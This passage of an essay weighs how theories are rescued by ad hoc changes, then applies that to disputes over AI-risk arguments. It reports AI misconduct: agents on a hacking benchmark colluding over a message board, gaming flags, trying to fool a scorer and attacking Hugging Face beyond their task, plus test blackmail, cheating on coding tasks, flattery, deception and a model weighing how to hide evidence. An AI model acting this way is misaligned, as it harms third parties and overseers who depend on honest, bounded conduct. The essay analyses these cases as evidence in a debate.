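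Others have tried to define "ad hoc" in terms of explanation or with a formula. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* applies the term to a solution that lacks an explanation or does not diagnose the problem. Votsis offers a numerical measure but admits that it can't be used in its current form. Schindler counts Planck's formula as ad hoc, but Scott does not. Hunt seems right that people could do without the word. They would still need to ask whether a change has an independent test and how much it leaves open, but the answers don't depend on taste.

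### Turning agreement with principles into odds

*The Coherence Principle*, by Raul Jimenez and three colleagues, tries to make this kind of judgement exact. One lists the principles that experiments have already confirmed, such as the conservation of energy, and counts how many of them a proposal breaks without independent justification. If the count is C, then

prior probability ∝ e^(−αC)

With α set to 1, each violation multiplies the probability by about 0.37. Bohr's view of beta decay violates three conservation laws, those of energy, momentum and angular momentum, while Pauli's particle violates none, so the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, in Pauli's favour.

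The results depend heavily on the list:

| Dispute | Principles on the list | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pauli against Bohr | Energy, momentum and angular momentum | 20 to 1 for Pauli |
| Pauli against Bohr | Energy alone | 2.7 to 1 for Pauli |
| Pauli against Bohr | Only rules already confirmed in beta decay | Even |
| Einstein against Newton | Newtonian physics of 1900 | 55 to 1 for Newton |
| Einstein against Newton | Special relativity, as of 1915 | 7 to 1 for Einstein |
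| Does beta decay treat left and right alike? | Mirror symmetry everywhere | 2.7 to 1 for yes, which is wrong |
| Does beta decay treat left and right alike? | Mirror symmetry only where confirmed | Even |

Jimenez and colleagues admit the risk of hindsight, and they allow only principles that experiments had confirmed before the dispute. They explain the failure over mirror symmetry by saying that nobody had tested the symmetry in weak interactions, the kind that cause beta decay, so it did not count as a confirmed principle for those interactions.

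Applying that explanation consistently gives even odds for Pauli and Bohr, though these odds are not in the paper. In 1930 nobody had confirmed the conservation of energy in beta decay either, and Bohr was arguing that it might fail there. If untested mirror symmetry comes off the list, untested energy conservation should come off too, and the 20 to 1 odds become even. One can reply that energy conservation had passed more tests in more kinds of process, and that Pauli's sealed box showed how strange the alternative was. Those are good arguments, but counting principles does not capture them.

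Even with energy and momentum on the list, 20 to 1 looks too high, because the two aren't independent. Under relativity, a process that conserves energy for every observer must also conserve momentum. Counting the two as one violation gives e², or about 7 to 1.

The method also doesn't distinguish Neptune from Vulcan. Both hypotheses add a planet and leave every principle intact, so both get the same advantage over a changed law of gravity. The method quantifies Le Verrier's reasoning, which was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan.

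Principles chosen after the outcomes are known can show only that a rule fits the past. That is worth something if the rule is simple and its users had few choices. Here its users chose the principles, the date, the field in which each principle applies and the four disputes, knowing every outcome. A forecast about a dispute that is still open is a better test, and the paper contains one. DESI's best fits imply that dark energy's ratio of pressure to density, w, used to be below −1 and has since risen above it. The simplest kind of dark-energy field cannot do this, so the method multiplies the odds on such a crossing by 0.37.

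But one forecast proves little. If α is 1, the proposal that breaks one more principle than its rival should win about 27 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that rate from a coin toss with a Bayes factor of 20 would require following roughly 27 disputes to their end.

### The trouble with famous cases

The table includes only rescues that somebody found worth writing about. Historians never hear of most rescues, such as when someone finds that an instrument has drifted or a sample is dirty and corrects the problem within a week. We therefore can't infer how often rescues succeed from the five in the table that were right and the eleven that were wrong.

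A list of famous cases can also create a pattern that does not exist. Imagine 1,000 rescues, half of them bold and half cautious, and suppose that boldness makes no difference, so that half of each kind are right. Writers like bold successes and cautionary tales about timid patching. They write up 10 per cent of the bold rescues that were right and of the cautious ones that were wrong, and 2 per cent of the rest:

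| | All rescues, right | All rescues, wrong | Written up, right | Written up, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 250 | 250 | 25 | 5 |
| Cautious | 250 | 250 | 5 | 25 |

Among the sixty cases in the books, 83 per cent of bold rescues succeed, compared with 17 per cent of cautious ones. A philosopher who studied those cases, however carefully, would conclude that boldness is a sign of truth.

The way episodes are chosen may well bias the literature on Lakatos's standard. According to Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, Lakatos wanted a theory of scientific method to make as many historical facts as possible rationally explainable, while accepting that it would never explain them all. That aim is sensible if the facts come from a fair sample, but if philosophers choose the episodes, a theory can score well because its supporters know which ones suit it. Nearly every discussion includes Neptune,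 but none mentions the small anomalies reported by lesser contemporaries of Lassell and Lescarbault.

Lakatos complained that Popper gave no grounds for thinking that theories which do well by Popper's rules are closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Lakatos needs such grounds as well. Part of what is missing is a record of how often progressive programmes, or rescues that passed their tests, turned out right.

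*The Coherence Principle* comes closest to giving a rate. It estimates that proposals that broke an established principle won 20 to 40 per cent of resolved disputes in modern particle physics and cosmology. If that is right, keeping the principles was usually the better choice in those fields. But the paper cites other works for this range instead of listing the disputes, so a reader can't check how they were chosen.

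A fair sample would have to start from anomalies rather than rescues. One could list every conflict between prediction and observation that a few journals reported in, say, 1900 to 1950, and draw cases at random, including those in which scientists changed the core theory or lost interest. Someone who ideally doesn't know the outcome would then record each rescue's features from documents written before it. Anyone qualified to do this would know how the Neptune case ended, but it would be quite feasible to find someone who doesn't know the outcome of an obscure dispute about specific heats. Unresolved cases would have to stay in the sample, marked as unresolved.

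Testing whether a feature helps rescues succeed would take many more settled cases than the sixteen in the table. If rescues with the feature succeed 60 per cent of the time and those without it 40 per cent, you would need about 95 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

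## What do these cases show about revised arguments for AI risk?

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe face much the same complaint that Popper made about Marxists and Freudians. Critics say that no observation before the catastrophe could count against the prediction, and that its supporters adjust their arguments whenever AI develops in a way they did not expect.

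Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the answer. Their main target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that training gives an AI preferences that nobody can predict and that almost certainly differ from ours. It concludes that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

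Barnett and colleagues want to know what the theory implies about weaker systems, though they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Millions of people use chatbots every day and hardly ever find one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office.

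The theory is slightly more testable than this suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour that they count in its favour, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and flattery. If such behaviour makes the theory more likely, then by Bayes' rule its absence would have made the theory less likely. Barnett and colleagues object that these failings are human, not alien, which is a fair point against the claim that AI has alien preferences. But a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too, as one of their readers commented on the Effective Altruism Forum.

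### The replies

Yudkowsky answered the general charge in March 2024, before the Mechanize essay, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme points out that past investors got back 144 per cent of their money after two years. He calls doubts about the scheme unfalsifiable, because the doubter can't say when it will collapse. But an honest fund and a fraud would both pay early investors, so the payments hardly help to distinguish them. Yudkowsky adds that being easy to refute is only one merit of a belief. If someone picks up a coin and says it always lands heads, a single toss has an even chance of refuting the claim, but it is still more sensible to assume the coin is fair.

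He then sketches five stages of AI. The earliest models are too weak to consider wiping people out. Models in the second stage talk about it wildly until their makers train them to stop. Those in the third have goals of their own, which training can still change, and those in the fourth hide their goals. In the last stage, models calculate that they would win, and act.

Yudkowsky is right that good behaviour is weak evidence when both hypotheses imply it, but then the case for worry has to rest on something else. People who distrust the parable's Ponzi scheme know of many similar frauds and know how hard it is to earn 20 per cent every year, whereas nobody has a comparable record of superintelligences. The parable also doesn't address the complaint that Yudkowsky reinterprets his claims after the event.

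In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. replies to that essay point by point. S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so it would have nothing to gain by trying. This resembles Bethe and Peierls's explanation of why nobody had seen a neutrino, but they estimated how rarely neutrinos interact with matter, whereas S.K. does not say how capable an AI must become before its good behaviour starts to count against the theory.

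Defenders of these arguments sometimes say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. For example, a beginner will lose to a chess program, though nobody can predict the moves. This is true of chess, but in some cases the route can be predicted too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where it will be next week.

In these essays, neither Barnett and colleagues nor Yudkowsky mentions Lakatos or epicycles, or makes the comparisons with neutrinos and planets. Barnett and colleagues compare the book's method with theology. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) uses a term Kuhn made famous, calling it a "paradigm shift" that people can now convey their intentions to a computer.

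### From not understanding to not caring

Older writings often illustrated the danger with a machine that follows its instructions to absurd lengths. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, later proved fairly good at doing what people mean. Critics say that MIRI's researchers first claimed that AI would fail to understand what people want, and now claim that it may understand but not be motivated to do it.

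People dispute whether the first claim was ever central. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett says explicitly that MIRI never expected an advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. He quotes MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which cites a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the agenda, a system must be able to work out the intended goals, and its designers must also build it to pursue them. So nobody invented the second claim to explain the success of chatbots, just as Pontecorvo did not invent neutrino oscillation to explain Davis's missing neutrinos.

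Barnett's own, narrower charge is that MIRI's researchers also expected trouble with a separate task, specifying, in a form people can inspect, which outcomes are good. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett thinks that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, comes close to doing this, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer.

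One assumption that did fail was that AI would learn English only just before it became too powerful to correct. In that case, nobody could have used its grasp of language to make it safe. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect models to handle language so well so early, and that this changed some of their views.

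How much less worried should they be? Suppose someone in 2016 gave each problem, specifying good outcomes and getting an AI to care about them, a 60 per cent chance of causing disaster, independently of the other. The total risk was then

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

If language models cut the first figure to 10 per cent, the total falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. Someone who had always put the first figure at 10 per cent has no estimate to revise. These numbers are invented, but they show that the remaining danger depends almost entirely on the second problem. The argument about who believed what is less important than it looks, because it affects how far particular people should have changed their minds.

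We should ask the same questions about the revised claim as about the historical rescues: what it rules out, what it implied beforehand, whether a rival implied the same, and what else it explains. "An AI may understand without being moved" rules out nothing, because "may" allows either outcome. A stronger version is that the harder companies train AI to succeed at tasks, the more often it will break rules it can state correctly when breaking them helps it succeed. This version would be wrong if such training left rule-breaking unchanged.

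*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* presents a rival view. It accepts that an AI could know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but suggests it may matter that current models learn such concepts very early in training, from an enormous amount of human writing. If it does, understanding and motivation might tend to develop together.

People break rules they understand, so the stronger version also explains much ordinary human misconduct. Evidence for it is therefore not yet evidence that AI will kill everyone.

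### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An agent passed by retrieving a piece of data called a flag from a program with a known weakness. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated on an improvised message board. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

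The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in anyway. This is close to what the revised claim describes. Comments on the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation* describe exceptions, including one agent that judged the plan malicious and stayed out of it, and another that took part in the attack but vetoed a proposal to manipulate people.

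Several earlier claims bear on the attack:

| Date | Claim | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | A learning system will exploit a badly designed reward | Yes |
| 2017 | Understanding the intended goal is not enough (MIRI) | Yes |
| 2023 | Near-future AI will not fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron (Barnett) | Probably not |
| April 2025 | Training AI to succeed at tasks will give it goals based on success (*AI 2027*) | Yes |
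| November 2025 | Reward hacking is among the most plausible risks (Barnett and colleagues) | Yes |

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The 1998 example comes from another commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay. A simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a target and received no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. The commenter argues that researchers knew about such behaviour before MIRI existed, so MIRI deserves no special credit for expecting it.

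*AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, was more specific. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics had said language models have no goals and only imitate people, so a model imitating a nice person will be nice. *AI 2027* replied that this would stop being true once companies trained models heavily on coding, hacking and similar tasks. Astral Codex Ten calls the attack a textbook case of this. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also helped write the forecast, so he is not a neutral judge. But the forecast came before the attack, and the sceptics he describes had no reason to expect one.

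Barnett could say that his 2023 forecast still stands because the agents in 2026 did not misread their instructions. But Soares used the broom to warn about a machine that goes to extreme lengths to meet its objective, and attacking another company to pass a test fits that description fairly well.

The attack helps much less in deciding between Barnett and colleagues and the book they criticise. Both give reason to expect reward hacking, so the Bayes factor is probably close to 1. They differ on the step from cheating on a test to seeking lasting power. METR, which evaluates AI, had already found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them. It knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In July the agents still seem to have been trying to pass a test.

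### Sceptics have changed their claims too

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A review posted under Yudkowsky's essay calls the comparison defensible at the time. It depended on the auxiliary hypothesis that dangerous AI was very far off. A sceptic today can drop that hypothesis and keep the conclusion by saying that AI is capable but controllable.

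That change is legitimate if it rules something out. Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. If so, serious failures should become rarer as companies learn from them, at least for a given amount of use. The July attack is some evidence against this, but the record over the next few years will be better evidence.

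A sceptic can also blame the circumstances. The agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards off, and Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* suggests they tried because their tasks were impossible and their training rewarded success. None of the AI Village agents overstepped when asked to reduce global poverty, but nobody was rewarding them for succeeding. This explanation is sensible, but it can't count against *AI 2027*, which gave rewards for success the same role. A sceptic who blames the test should expect no similar attack from agents with normal safeguards and solvable tasks, and should say so in advance.

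### Where the comparison is weak

Newton's law implied a definite position for Uranus on any given night. Arguments about AI risk, by contrast, are forecasts about a technology that people are still designing, and they seldom yield a number that could turn out wrong. They also come from many people, so if one researcher said that AI would misunderstand us and another said that it would not care, neither has revised an argument. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that no single text represents the views of everyone who worries about AI.

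AI companies also change their models in response to what they observe. Mercury's orbit stayed the same after Le Verrier published his results, but a company that catches a model talking about taking over will train it to stop. If the next model doesn't talk about taking over, the training may have removed the problem or only the talk. Reading a model's internal states could help show which. Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which Anthropic read the internal states of its model Claude Mythos while the model, which had come across the answers to a test, was considering how to hide the evidence.

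Changes in how worried people are don't provide a simple test either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people who think doom unlikely should generally expect to become less worried as evidence comes in, so growing steadily more worried is a warning sign about their reasoning. But sometimes worry should rise. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by some date, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it arrives. The risk is 5 per cent now and will rise to 10 per cent if the AI arrives, even if no disaster follows.

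Above all, nobody can wait for the decisive observation as astronomers who doubted Vulcan could wait for the next eclipse, because a catastrophe that confirmed the book's theory would leave nobody to act on the result. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that safety methods must work the first time an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which people can find and correct mistakes. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI too weak to overpower humanity behaves like one strong enough to do so.

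Governments must decide what to do before that question has an answer, and Lakatos's standard was not designed for such decisions. A poorly tested hypothesis with a 5 per cent chance of being true can justify expensive precautions if the harm would be great enough, though the precautions also have drawbacks, including the loss of benefits from any AI that people do not build. Barnett and colleagues call the book's arguments a poor basis for public policy. The lack of direct evidence is a good reason to reject the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but it does not show that the risk is small enough to ignore.
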